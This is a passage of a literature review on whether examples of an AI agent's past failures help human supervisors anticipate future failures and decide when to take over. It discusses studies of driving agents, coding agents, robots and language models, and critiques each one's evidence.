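Most of these experiments asked people about an agent as a whole. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) instead asked people when they would step in. The "terminator" is a person who can stop an agent and take control for a while, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The researchers simulated a car on a four-lane motorway. It drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy that either only accelerated or only slowed down.

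The 160 participants first watched a summary made up of five drives. They then answered ten questions, each with two new scenes that paused partway through. For each question, they chose the scene in which they would rather take over. In five questions, one scene stopped just as the car was about to drive badly. The other five had no clear right answer and didn't count. Participants therefore had to anticipate poor driving in situations they hadn't seen, which none of the experiments with Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man or the grid required.

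The experiment compared good summaries with bad ones. To rate a summary, the researchers trained a program to imitate the car using only the five drives in the summary, and then tested it on other drives. The score was

(1/n) Σ log P(a | s),

where the sum covers n recorded decisions, and P(a | s) is the probability the program gave to the action the car really took. If it gave every action a probability of 0.9, the score would be about −0.11. At 0.5 it would be −0.69. Because there were too many possible sets of five drives to test them all, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combined drives from high-scoring summaries to make new ones.

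This method uses the program as a stand-in for a person, much as SimEvals does, and the program's choice of summary also helped real people. Those who saw a high-scoring summary chose the right scene more often than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). They were also more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane.

This result is more convincing because participants had to choose between two scenes, so becoming more suspicious of the car in general would not have helped them. On a real drive, though, there is only one scene and usually nothing is wrong, so the result doesn't show whether they would have stepped in at the right times. The study also had no group without a summary, so the good summaries may have taught people something, or the bad ones may have misled them. The car's weakness was also unusually easy to describe, since it depended only on the lane.

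A more basic difference is that the researchers chose the summaries to show how the car behaved rather than to show it failing. A pilot study gives a reason to be careful about including failures. Participants saw a summary and had to identify the same agent among others with clearly different policies. If the summary contained collisions, they tended to match it to scenes with collisions, regardless of the agents' speeds and lane changes. The most memorable part of a summary was therefore not necessarily the most useful, since someone who remembers only that the car crashed may miss that it was in the left lane.

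Menkes and colleagues showed people the summaries in advance because a driver may not have time to study an explanation and then decide whether to intervene. The delivery robot's supervisor has more time, but she faces the same problem if the example appears when the robot is already rolling towards the wet floor. She would have to compare two corridors, judge whether the difference matters and walk over before the robot reaches the door.

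### Mistakes the agent has learned not to make

Some examples of bad behaviour don't tell people what an agent is likely to do wrong. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) borrowed a method from mathematics teaching, in which pupils find and correct the mistake in a wrong solution. Participants learned how two simulated robots behaved, one that delivered packages and preferred to avoid mud, and another that could pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently. Narayan replaced the mud and other features with coloured shapes so that participants couldn't rely on everyday knowledge. They watched demonstrations in which the robot acted wrongly, corrected them to match its real policy, and later predicted its actions in new settings.

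Narayan's findings suggest that people remember a policy for longer when they see incorrect demonstrations and put their reasoning into words. This supports the idea that people can learn from errors as well as from good behaviour, and the test used new states. But the errors were not the robot's own, so participants learned what it would not do. A supervisor who sees a real failure needs to learn what the robot may well do again.

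Real failures can have the same problem if they come from the agent's training. Agents that learn by trial and error make many mistakes, so their training records could supply many failure examples. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) used such records to explain the decisions of a simulated self-driving car. The car kept a table with a value for every action in every state, and each experience updated one value. In the last part of its training, 75,614 of 344,627 updates involved a bad event, usually a minor one such as touching the edge of the lane.

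Because the record was complete, the researchers could replay the training without certain experiences and see what table would have resulted. The trained car completed the route from 33 of 40 starting positions. After a replay without the bad experiences, it completed the route from none of them. The result was the same when the researchers kept the bad experiences but removed their penalties.

For 25 of the 47 decisions the researchers examined, removing a single bad experience was enough to change what the car chose. At one point on the route, for example, the car braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead. It had tried going straight in training episode 435 and had left the road, which lowered the value of that action from 41.65 to 32.53. Without this experience, the car would have gone straight again.

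Irfan and colleagues tested these explanations by replaying the training record, which doesn't show whether people could use them. The explanations do show that a past failure can be highly informative about an agent and still be a bad warning. In the recording from episode 435, the car leaves the road at exactly the place where it now brakes because of that failure. A supervisor who saw the recording without its date would want to take over there, although the car has already learned to avoid that mistake. A log meant for supervisors should therefore contain failures of the finished policy. If developers include failures from training, they should first check that the agent still makes the same choice.

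## What do people conclude from seeing an agent fail once?

A supervisor who sees the delivery robot get stuck in a wet doorway may over-generalise, deciding that the robot is generally incompetent and expecting it to fail in states that have little in common with the doorway. Or she may under-generalise, dismissing the failure as a one-off and expecting no more trouble at the next wet doorway than she did before.

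Suppose the robot gets stuck on 40 per cent of deliveries through wet doorways and 5 per cent of other deliveries. Before the failure, the supervisor expected a rate of 5 per cent for both.

| | Wet doorways | Other deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure rate | 40% | 5% |
| Expected by a supervisor who over-generalises | 40% | 40% |
| Expected by a supervisor who under-generalises | 5% | 5% |

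A supervisor who over-generalises is right about similar states but far too pessimistic about distant ones, while one who under-generalises is right about distant states but far too optimistic about similar ones. Each expects the same failure rate in every state, so neither can tell which deliveries will fail. They differ only in response bias, their overall tendency to predict failure.

Whether always taking over or never taking over is the more costly mistake depends on the price of a failure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 deliveries go through wet doorways, and 855 of the other 900 succeed without help. In the game with Marvin, a success earns 4 cents and a failure loses 16. At those rates, taking over only at wet doorways earns 855 × 4 − 45 × 16 = 2,700 cents, never taking over earns 2,300 cents, and always taking over earns nothing. If a failure loses 60 cents instead, taking over only at wet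 doorways earns 720 cents, never taking over loses 1,440 cents, and always taking over still earns nothing.

Either conclusion could be correct for some robot. A robot with a broken wheel will do badly everywhere, and one that slipped on a dropped glove may never slip again. A single failure is consistent with many rules about when a robot fails, so people have to choose among them using what they already believe about agents.

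### From one answer to other questions

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people fill this gap with language models. They call the way people extend what they have seen to new questions the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f). It is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing how f answered another question, x′. The effect of seeing that answer is

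Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f),

where b(x | f) is the person's belief beforehand. If someone gives a model a 70 per cent chance of answering a question, sees it get another one wrong and lowers the chance to 50 per cent, Δ is −0.2.

Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 test tasks, ranging from law and literature to reasoning puzzles. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, people usually left their estimate unchanged. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, used more of those pairs, and collected 18,972 examples in total.

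BERT, a small language model, achieved an AUROC of 0.81 in predicting whether a person's belief would change. A predictor using only whether the model being judged had answered the earlier question correctly achieved 0.60. People's generalisations are therefore fairly systematic and depend on what the questions are about.

Wrong answers changed people's beliefs about other questions more often than right ones did. For 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46 per cent chance of a changed belief after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. The true figures are probably lower, because BERT was trained mainly on pairs chosen for their influence, but the survey responses showed the same pattern. BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would be very likely to change people's beliefs about a question on metabolism. It also predicted that a right answer to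 a simple question about colour would be unlikely to change their beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to.

People seem to generalise mostly to questions that look related. This works only if the model tends to get such questions right or wrong together. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked which positions football players held after swapping places, but failed a question with almost the same wording. People who had seen the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

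Vafa and colleagues also scored how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight models. For each question the score was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the belief that it would be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They averaged this over pairs of questions and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1. A higher α represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). GPT-4 had the best score when this threshold was 50 per cent (0.569) and the worst when it was 99 per cent (0.379, against 0.392 for the best model, the much smaller Alpaca). The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

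The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so scores of 0.379 and 0.392 both mean that people would have given the model a little over a 60 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly. BERT estimated people's beliefs, and all eight models are now several generations old. The scores also combine cases where people had seen a right answer with cases where they had seen a wrong one, so they don't show whether seeing a failure made people's predictions more accurate.

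Other work suggests that people generalise more broadly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Someone who expects this would take a failure at one task as a sign of weakness at others. This seems to conflict with the pilot by Vafa and colleagues, in which most random pairs had no effect. Perhaps people expect abilities to be correlated but think a single answer is too little evidence to act on.

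### Failing at something easy

People may also judge a failure by how hard the task would be for a person. In laboratory experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), people treated an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy, and its successes on tasks that humans find hard, as highly informative about its overall performance. This would be reasonable with a human colleague, since somebody who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus. But an AI that fails an easy task may still do well overall, so people who reason this way may reject a useful system. In a laboratory experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants also predicted other people's choices much more accurately than those of generative AI.

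The delivery robot's supervisor would therefore lose more trust if the robot got stuck at a wide, dry doorway than if it got stuck on a steep ramp, even if both failures were equally unhelpful for predicting how it would do in the rest of the building.

A later experiment found less of this effect in people's behavior. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Participants paid a randomly drawn price and used the tool only if their bid was at least that high, which gave them a reason to bid what the chance was worth to them.

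The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.161). Errors on easy diagrams did have a slightly worse effect on participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis of people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams.

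If participants cared only about their average winnings, a bid of 27 cents for a 50-cent reward would imply that they saw a 54 per cent chance of success, and a bid of 21 cents would imply 42 per cent. The tool's success rate in the demonstration fell much further, from 90 to 50 per cent. People may have reacted too little to the errors, but their bids also reflected their dislike of risk and doubts about writing a good prompt.

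Anthis and colleagues measured reliance, but average reliance may not show how well people predict failures. Suppose one participant has learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams and another has learned that it fails on complex ones. If both bid high where they expect success and low where they expect failure, their average bids could be identical, even though both know where the tool is weak. The experiment also doesn't show how much the first failure matters, because every group saw errors.

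### Watching the car crash first

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) measured both people's attitude to an agent and the accuracy of their predictions. Its 231 online participants watched a one-minute video of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway. The car followed the same policy in both versions of the video, but it reached a finish line in one and crashed into another car at the end of the other.

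Participants then watched four eight-second clips, predicted what the car would do next, and rated their confidence. The options included moving right and speeding up, or keeping its speed and hitting the car ahead. Afterwards they answered the same four questions with an explanation of the car's whole policy. Different groups saw the same information as a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a short program made of if-else rules.

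The researchers scored each person's improvement as

Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b,

where a stands for after the explanation, b for before it, and each sum covers the four clips. δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was wrong about a clip with a confidence of 0.6, then right with a confidence of 0.8, would gain 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points.

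People who had seen the crash had a worse attitude toward the agent, including whether using it was a good idea (p < 0.05). They didn't rate it significantly less useful or harder to use, and the trust result was inconclusive because the data didn't meet the test's assumptions. Seeing the crash had no significant effect on their improvement score. The paper's abstract lists watching the crash among the factors that can affect an explanation's usefulness, but the detailed results support this only for attitude.

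In this study, the crash changed how people felt about the agent but not how well they learned to predict it. But the score measures how much people gained from the explanation, so we can't tell from it whether the crash helped or harmed their first predictions, which would be the closest thing to a test of a failure example. Tambwekar and Gombolay also mention a parallel study from 2023 in which people who first saw a failure made less accurate decisions.

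The format of the explanation mattered more. Out of four predictions, people got 1.14 more right with the decision tree than with the paragraph, and 1.26 more than with the simplified text. Their ratings were again a poor guide to which explanation helped them predict, since they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. The tree's advantage over the simplified text in the improvement score was smaller for people with little experience of computer science, and only 46 participants reported having any.

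### Users who have met the failure before

A supervisor who has dealt with several stuck robots may take a new failure more calmly than someone who has only seen a picture of a stuck robot. The survey by Mittal and colleagues seems to support this. Its users gave 365 ratings of types of failure: 187 of failures they had encountered, 114 of failures they hadn't encountered but considered plausible, and 64 of failures they considered implausible. On five-point scales, they rated failures they had encountered as 0.60 points less severe than the plausible ones, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again. Compared with the implausible failures, the differences were 0.84 and 0.98 points.

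The paper describes this as an effect of experience, but the survey shows only an association. Users who had encountered a failure may have been thinking of a mild case, such as a deleted file they could restore, while the others imagined something worse. Willingness to delegate may also have come first, because people who hand over more kinds of work will encounter more kinds of failure. The researchers also recruited frequent users of agents, so anyone who had given up on agents after a serious failure was unlikely to take part. Their statistical model accounted for some users being more relaxed than others in general, but not for a user being relaxed about one particular failure because she knows how to undo it.

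Mittal and colleagues compare the pattern to research on risky choices, which found that people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. Users who had never experienced a failure had only a scenario of about 150 words to judge from, much as a new supervisor would have only a failure example. If this explains the ratings, the example may alarm her more than dealing with the failure herself would.

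Users may be willing to delegate again and still take precautions against the failure. One user rated an agent's unrequested changes as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate such work again. But this user had discarded the changes, redone the repair, and begun to review every change before accepting it. The survey measured users' opinions of failures and their willingness to delegate, but didn't test whether users who had experienced a failure could predict when it would happen again.

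### How long does suspicion last?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed what people did after a failure. In each of two rounds, 36 participants completed three short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks in another, and visibly failed the checks in the third. The order varied between participants, but each person had the same order in both rounds.

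Participants fixed 38.9 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, and 40 per cent of those that came after it. This suggests that seeing the failure had no effect on how many silent defects they fixed, but the test is weak because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

The delay between the two seemed to matter. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24. When they did one task with correct code in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (p = 0.046). (Together these make 13 of 35, or 37 per cent, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) Only six people had a correct task in between. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 8 per cent of those in one task and 75 per cent in another. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty,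 but Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

If one success is enough to make people relax, a failure example shown during training may do little to keep a supervisor alert a week later, after the robot has completed hundreds of deliveries. She would need to see the example shortly before the robot reaches the risky doorway.

Participants fixed 27.8 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51.4 per cent in the second. By the second round they had seen the results of their first three solutions, so many knew that they had missed something. This may explain the improvement, but so could practice. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds (about 92 per cent of attempts in the first and 91 per cent in the second), but they recognised the defect more often, in 54.3 per cent of attempts, up from 30.6 per cent.

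The study measured whether people found errors in finished code, not whether they could predict them, but it shows why suspicion alone may not be enough. In 65 of the 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect, participants made some check beyond the required one. In 23 attempts, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts in which they left the defect unresolved.

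In one task, the agent's code for a billing system ignored refunds. Participants could expose this bug by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Testing cancelled charges, however carefully, would not expose it. Seeing the agent fail in an earlier task could remind participants that it made mistakes, but they would still have to think of testing refunds themselves.

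## Do rules, stated causes or several examples work better than one failure?

A supervisor who sees a picture of the robot stuck in a doorway still has to work out why it got stuck and which other deliveries could fail the same way. A developer could add a rule ("the robot gets stuck when the floor is wet and the door is narrower than 70 cm"), a cause ("the wheels slipped on the water") or more examples. Any of these could help her choose among the seven rules that fit the original failure. But someone has to find the rule or cause first, and a wrong one may mislead her more than a failure with no explanation.

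### Stating the rule

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rules, examples and no explanation. Healthy people imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and were using a program that advised them on their insulin dose. People who received rules learned when the program's advice would have changed. For instance, the program might advise a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, but would have advised a normal dose if it had been above 30. People who received examples saw two past situations, both as similar as possible to the present one. The same advice had proved correct in one, and different advice had proved correct in the other.

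The hypothesis in *Evaluating XAI* was that rules would help people understand the program and examples would persuade people to follow it. The paper found that rules made people somewhat better at identifying which factor had decided the advice, but neither rules nor examples taught people to predict what the program would do. Both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than giving no explanation.

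The likely reason, according to van der Waa and colleagues, is that both kinds of explanation describe a single decision but not the reasoning behind it. This may also be why people could name the deciding factor but not predict the next decision. If the supervisor reads that the robot turned back because a door was narrower than 70 cm, she can name door width as the reason, but she still doesn't know what the robot will do at a wide door with a heavy parcel.

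A rule drawn from many runs would cover more situations than one failure would. Unlike one failure, it could also give the supervisor a rate to compare with her threshold for taking over, such as "stuck on 9 of 12 deliveries through wet, narrow doors". The format matters too, since Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants predicted a car's actions better from a decision tree of its whole policy than from a paragraph of text.

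The insulin experiment is a poor guide to failure examples because its examples showed only correct advice, which gave people no reason to doubt the program. A failure example would more likely make people doubt the program too much.

### Stating the cause

The first experiment in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* tested what an explanation of a failure needs to include. Online participants watched a simulated robot fail to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, then identified the cause and a remedy. When the object was hidden, for example, one group read only that the robot couldn't find it. A second group also read that the object was hidden from view, a reason the paper calls context. Instead of context, a third group read the history, which was the robot's last successful step (it had finished scanning the objects around it). A fourth group received both context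 and history, and a fifth received no explanation.

Everyone first diagnosed six failures without help and then twelve more, so the researchers could measure how much each person improved. They excluded ten people who made no mistakes on the first six, which left 70. People who received context improved more at identifying causes than people who received no explanation (p = 0.0012) or learned only about the robot's actions. They also improved more at finding remedies than people who received no explanation (p = 0.007).

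The evidence for history is weaker. The two groups that received it improved more than the group without an explanation, but one of them also received context, and both learned which action had failed. This comparison therefore can't show what history alone added.

Identifying the cause was also an easy test for people who received context, because the explanation nearly gave them the answer. For example, someone who has just read that the object was hidden from view only has to recognise this as the cause. Finding a remedy takes one more step, usually a short one.

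Participants diagnosed failures that had already happened, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have anticipated them. A stated cause could warn a user of later failures if the user can see the cause in advance. A supervisor who learns that the robot failed because a bottle hid the milk carton can expect trouble the next time she sees a carton behind a bottle. But the paper also includes internal failures, which come from the robot's hardware or software and leave no visible sign in its surroundings. Explanations with both context and history were especially valuable for these failures, which would also be the hardest for a user to anticipate.

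In the first experiment, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. They then trained a program to write explanations using simulated failures in the kitchen, and tested it on failures in an office. Its wording matched the correct explanation about 82 per cent of the time. In a second experiment with 41 people, the program's explanations helped participants identify causes, and the results did not differ significantly from those with the researchers' explanations.

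With only 12 to 15 people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also trained ten versions of the program and picked the one that did best on the office failures used in the experiment, so it would probably do worse on new failures. The program sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects. A user who believed the wrong cause might move the wrong thing, then watch for the wrong sign on the robot's next attempt.

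### Showing what the agent needed

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, explain a failure with a picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to act as the user wanted. Their agent learns a world model, which estimates what will follow from an action. The researchers train a second model that works backwards. If s is a state, a an action and t the time, the two models estimate

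Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ).

Suppose the robot drove into the wet corridor, but the supervisor wanted it to wait. The first model predicts the state that waiting would have led to. The second model then uses the agent's training experience to estimate what the world would have looked like just before that state. The result might be a picture of a corridor with a person in the way.

To test these pictures, the researchers trained agents to make coffee in a simple video game. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The agents practised in a fixed layout until they had in effect memorised it. When the researchers then moved, blocked or removed one object, the agents failed or wasted effort.

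All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent needed. Participants then chose an object from one list of four and what had happened to it from another, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The table shows how many were right.

| What the researchers changed | With pictures | Without pictures |
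|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

Both groups saw the recorded failure, so this is a fairly direct test of what an explanation adds. People who saw only the failure did much better than chance, but still got the cause wrong almost three times in four.

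People did worst when the missing object wasn't needed for the recipe, with only one of 33 finding the cause. They may have ruled the object out because it didn't matter for making coffee, even though the agent depended on it. A supervisor could make the same mistake if the robot navigated by a potted plant that somebody has since moved.

Someone who knows that the agent depends on an object being in its usual place can expect trouble when she sees the object somewhere else, but Singh and colleagues didn't test this. The failures they studied were also unusually simple, since each had one cause and the agents hadn't been trained on such changes. The delivery robot, by contrast, may get stuck for several reasons at once, in a corridor it has passed through hundreds of times.

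The pictures may be least reliable in unfamiliar states, where users need them most, because the backward model learns from the same experience as the agent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may need broader training to give good predictions for those states. People who saw the pictures also reported more trust than the other group, although they had watched the agent do badly four times. Both groups spent about three and a half minutes on each failure, so the pictures suit training better than live warnings.

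### One mistake or two

Unlike the examples in the insulin experiment, those in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) could reveal the AI system's mistakes. The 26 participants judged either whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year or which of five professions they had, first alone and then with the system's prediction. For half of the predictions, participants saw how much each feature or word had contributed. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the system's prediction and the correct answer for each.

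On their own, participants judged 61.1 per cent of incomes and 60.0 per cent of professions correctly. With the feature weights they scored 60.6 and 64.4 per cent, and with the similar cases 71.1 and 71.2 per cent. The AI was right on 62.5 per cent of the cases they judged, because the researchers deliberately included many of its mistakes.

Chen and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. Participants always judged each case alone first, so practice may explain part of the gain. No condition showed the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the prediction itself may also explain part of it. But these problems affect both kinds of explanation equally, and the similar cases still did better than the feature weights.

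The published counts also show how informative a mistake on a similar case is. The next table combines the 208 decisions participants made with similar cases in both tasks.

| Similar cases the AI got wrong | AI wrong this time | Participants right when AI wrong | Participants right when AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33 of 126 (26%) | 9 of 33 | 87 of 93 |
| One | 22 of 59 (37%) | 5 of 22 | 27 of 37 |
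| Both | 23 of 23 (100%) | 20 of 23 | no such decisions |

When the AI had been wrong on both similar cases, it was always wrong on the new one, but when it had been wrong on only one, it was wrong 37 per cent of the time. That was also its overall error rate in the study, so showing one mistake beside one success gave participants almost no information beyond that rate.

Seeing two of the AI's mistakes helped participants, but seeing one did not. After seeing one mistake, they were right about as rarely as after seeing none when the AI was wrong, and they did worse when the AI was right. In all ten decisions they got wrong after seeing one mistake when the AI was right, they had also been wrong on their own. The mistake may have encouraged them to stick with their first answer, or these cases may have been harder.

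Participants could have done better still in the income task, which had only two possible answers. If they had chosen the other answer whenever the AI had got both similar cases wrong, and followed the AI otherwise, they would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

These counts come from few people, and each person made eight of the decisions. The similar cases also came from the AI's training data. AI systems usually do best on cases they trained on, so a mistake on one of those may be a stronger sign of trouble than an old failure in the robot's log.

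More importantly, the program searched for similar cases regardless of their outcome. Finding two mistakes was informative because the search could have found two successes instead. A log of only failures can't provide this kind of evidence.

Similar cases can also draw people's attention to features they had missed. One participant rejected the AI's guess that someone was a teacher after noticing that the biography, like those of two professors, mentioned "sophisticated" art venues. This might especially help a new supervisor who doesn't yet know what to look for. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8 to 70.0 per cent with similar cases, and to 52.5 per cent with feature weights. Some improvement was likely anyway, because people picked for low scores tend to score higher the next time.

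### Cases that support the AI's answer

A much larger experiment found no such advantage. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer questions about short stories, such as what an imaginary person would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on 5 of the 14 questions in the main part. One group saw three earlier stories with their answers. Six groups received other explanations, including decision trees and the probability of each answer, and an eighth group received none.

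On a scale from 30 to 210, people gave the earlier stories an average of 172 for how well they explained the agent, compared with 145 for probabilities and 158 for no explanation. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly, how often they accepted the agent's suggestions or how much they trusted it.

Silva and colleagues still conclude that explainability significantly improves performance. Their evidence is that people who rated their agent as more explainable answered slightly more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.15). But people who found the questions easy may also have found the explanations clearer, so the correlation doesn't show that the explanations helped.

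The study's design gave participants little chance to learn when the agent would fail. The researchers wrote every explanation by hand to support the agent's suggestion, even when the suggestion was wrong. They also told participants that each question came with a different agent, so participants had no reason to look for one agent's weaknesses.

Chen and colleagues suggest a similar reason for an earlier result by Wang and Yin, who found no advantage for examples over feature weights. Wang and Yin had shown people only cases that the AI got right. Together, these studies suggest that examples help people spot an AI's mistakes only if the examples can include its mistakes. But the studies differ in their tasks, and the only one with a positive result is the smallest.

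### Choosing a set of cases

If a developer shows several failures, the failures should differ in ways that eliminate possible rules. If the robot's second failure was also on a wet floor at a narrow door, but with a light parcel instead of a heavy one, three of the seven rules remain: "wet", "narrow" and "wet and narrow". If the parcel was light and the door was wide, only "wet" remains.

The failure second nearest to the current state may therefore be a poor second example, because it will often be almost the same as the nearest. But the supervisor can eliminate rules by comparing two failures only if both had the same cause. The robot may have failed once because it slipped on water and the next time because a bearing was worn.

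Narayan taught people about simulated robots with a set of demonstrations that earlier researchers had chosen on a similar principle. The robots followed a path that maximised their total reward, which was a weighted sum of features such as the number of steps and the amount of mud. Each demonstration therefore reveals something about the weights w:

wᵀ(μ* − μ) ≥ 0.

Here μ* is the feature count along the robot's path, and μ is the feature count along another path it could have taken. The formula means the robot's path must be worth at least as much as the other one.

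In an invented example, the robot loses 1 point for each step. It takes six steps around a patch of mud instead of four through it, so the penalty for mud must be at least 2 points. If the robot later drives through a similar patch to save five steps, the penalty can't be more than 5. A program chooses demonstrations like these by keeping a list of weights a learner might believe in. It gives less importance to weights that conflict with the demonstrations so far, then looks for a demonstration that would correct the likely remaining misconceptions.

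This method doesn't apply directly to failures. It relies on the robot doing what its reward favours, but a robot may get stuck on a wet floor because it can't detect water. A developer could still use the same idea to choose failures and successes that eliminate wrong beliefs about when the robot fails.

All of Narayan's participants saw the same demonstrations, but they practised in different ways. One group predicted the robot's path in new settings. A second group also explained their predictions. A third group saw wrong paths, explained what was wrong with them and corrected them. Most of these paths were mistakes that learners had commonly made in an earlier study, not mistakes by the robot.

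Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test a day or so later. The thesis abstract claims that wrong demonstrations and explaining one's reasoning improve retention, but the groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct predictions in the first test (p = 0.528), the number in the second (p = 0.873) or the change between them (p = 0.590). The first group got slightly worse between the tests and the other two slightly better.

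Even this trend doesn't favour wrong examples in particular. Narayan also measured how much worse participants' predicted paths were than the best path, and those who only explained their predictions improved most on this measure. But five of the 13 people in that group didn't return, compared with two in each of the other groups, so those who returned may have been unusually motivated. The experiment also can't rule out a benefit from wrong examples. Narayan estimates that a study would need at least 20 people in each group, and perhaps 40.

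A developer could still choose examples the way Narayan chose the wrong paths. Supervisors would first predict which recorded deliveries had failed, and the developer would look for their most common mistake. If most supervisors expected the robot to get stuck at every narrow door, the best example to add might be a successful delivery through one.
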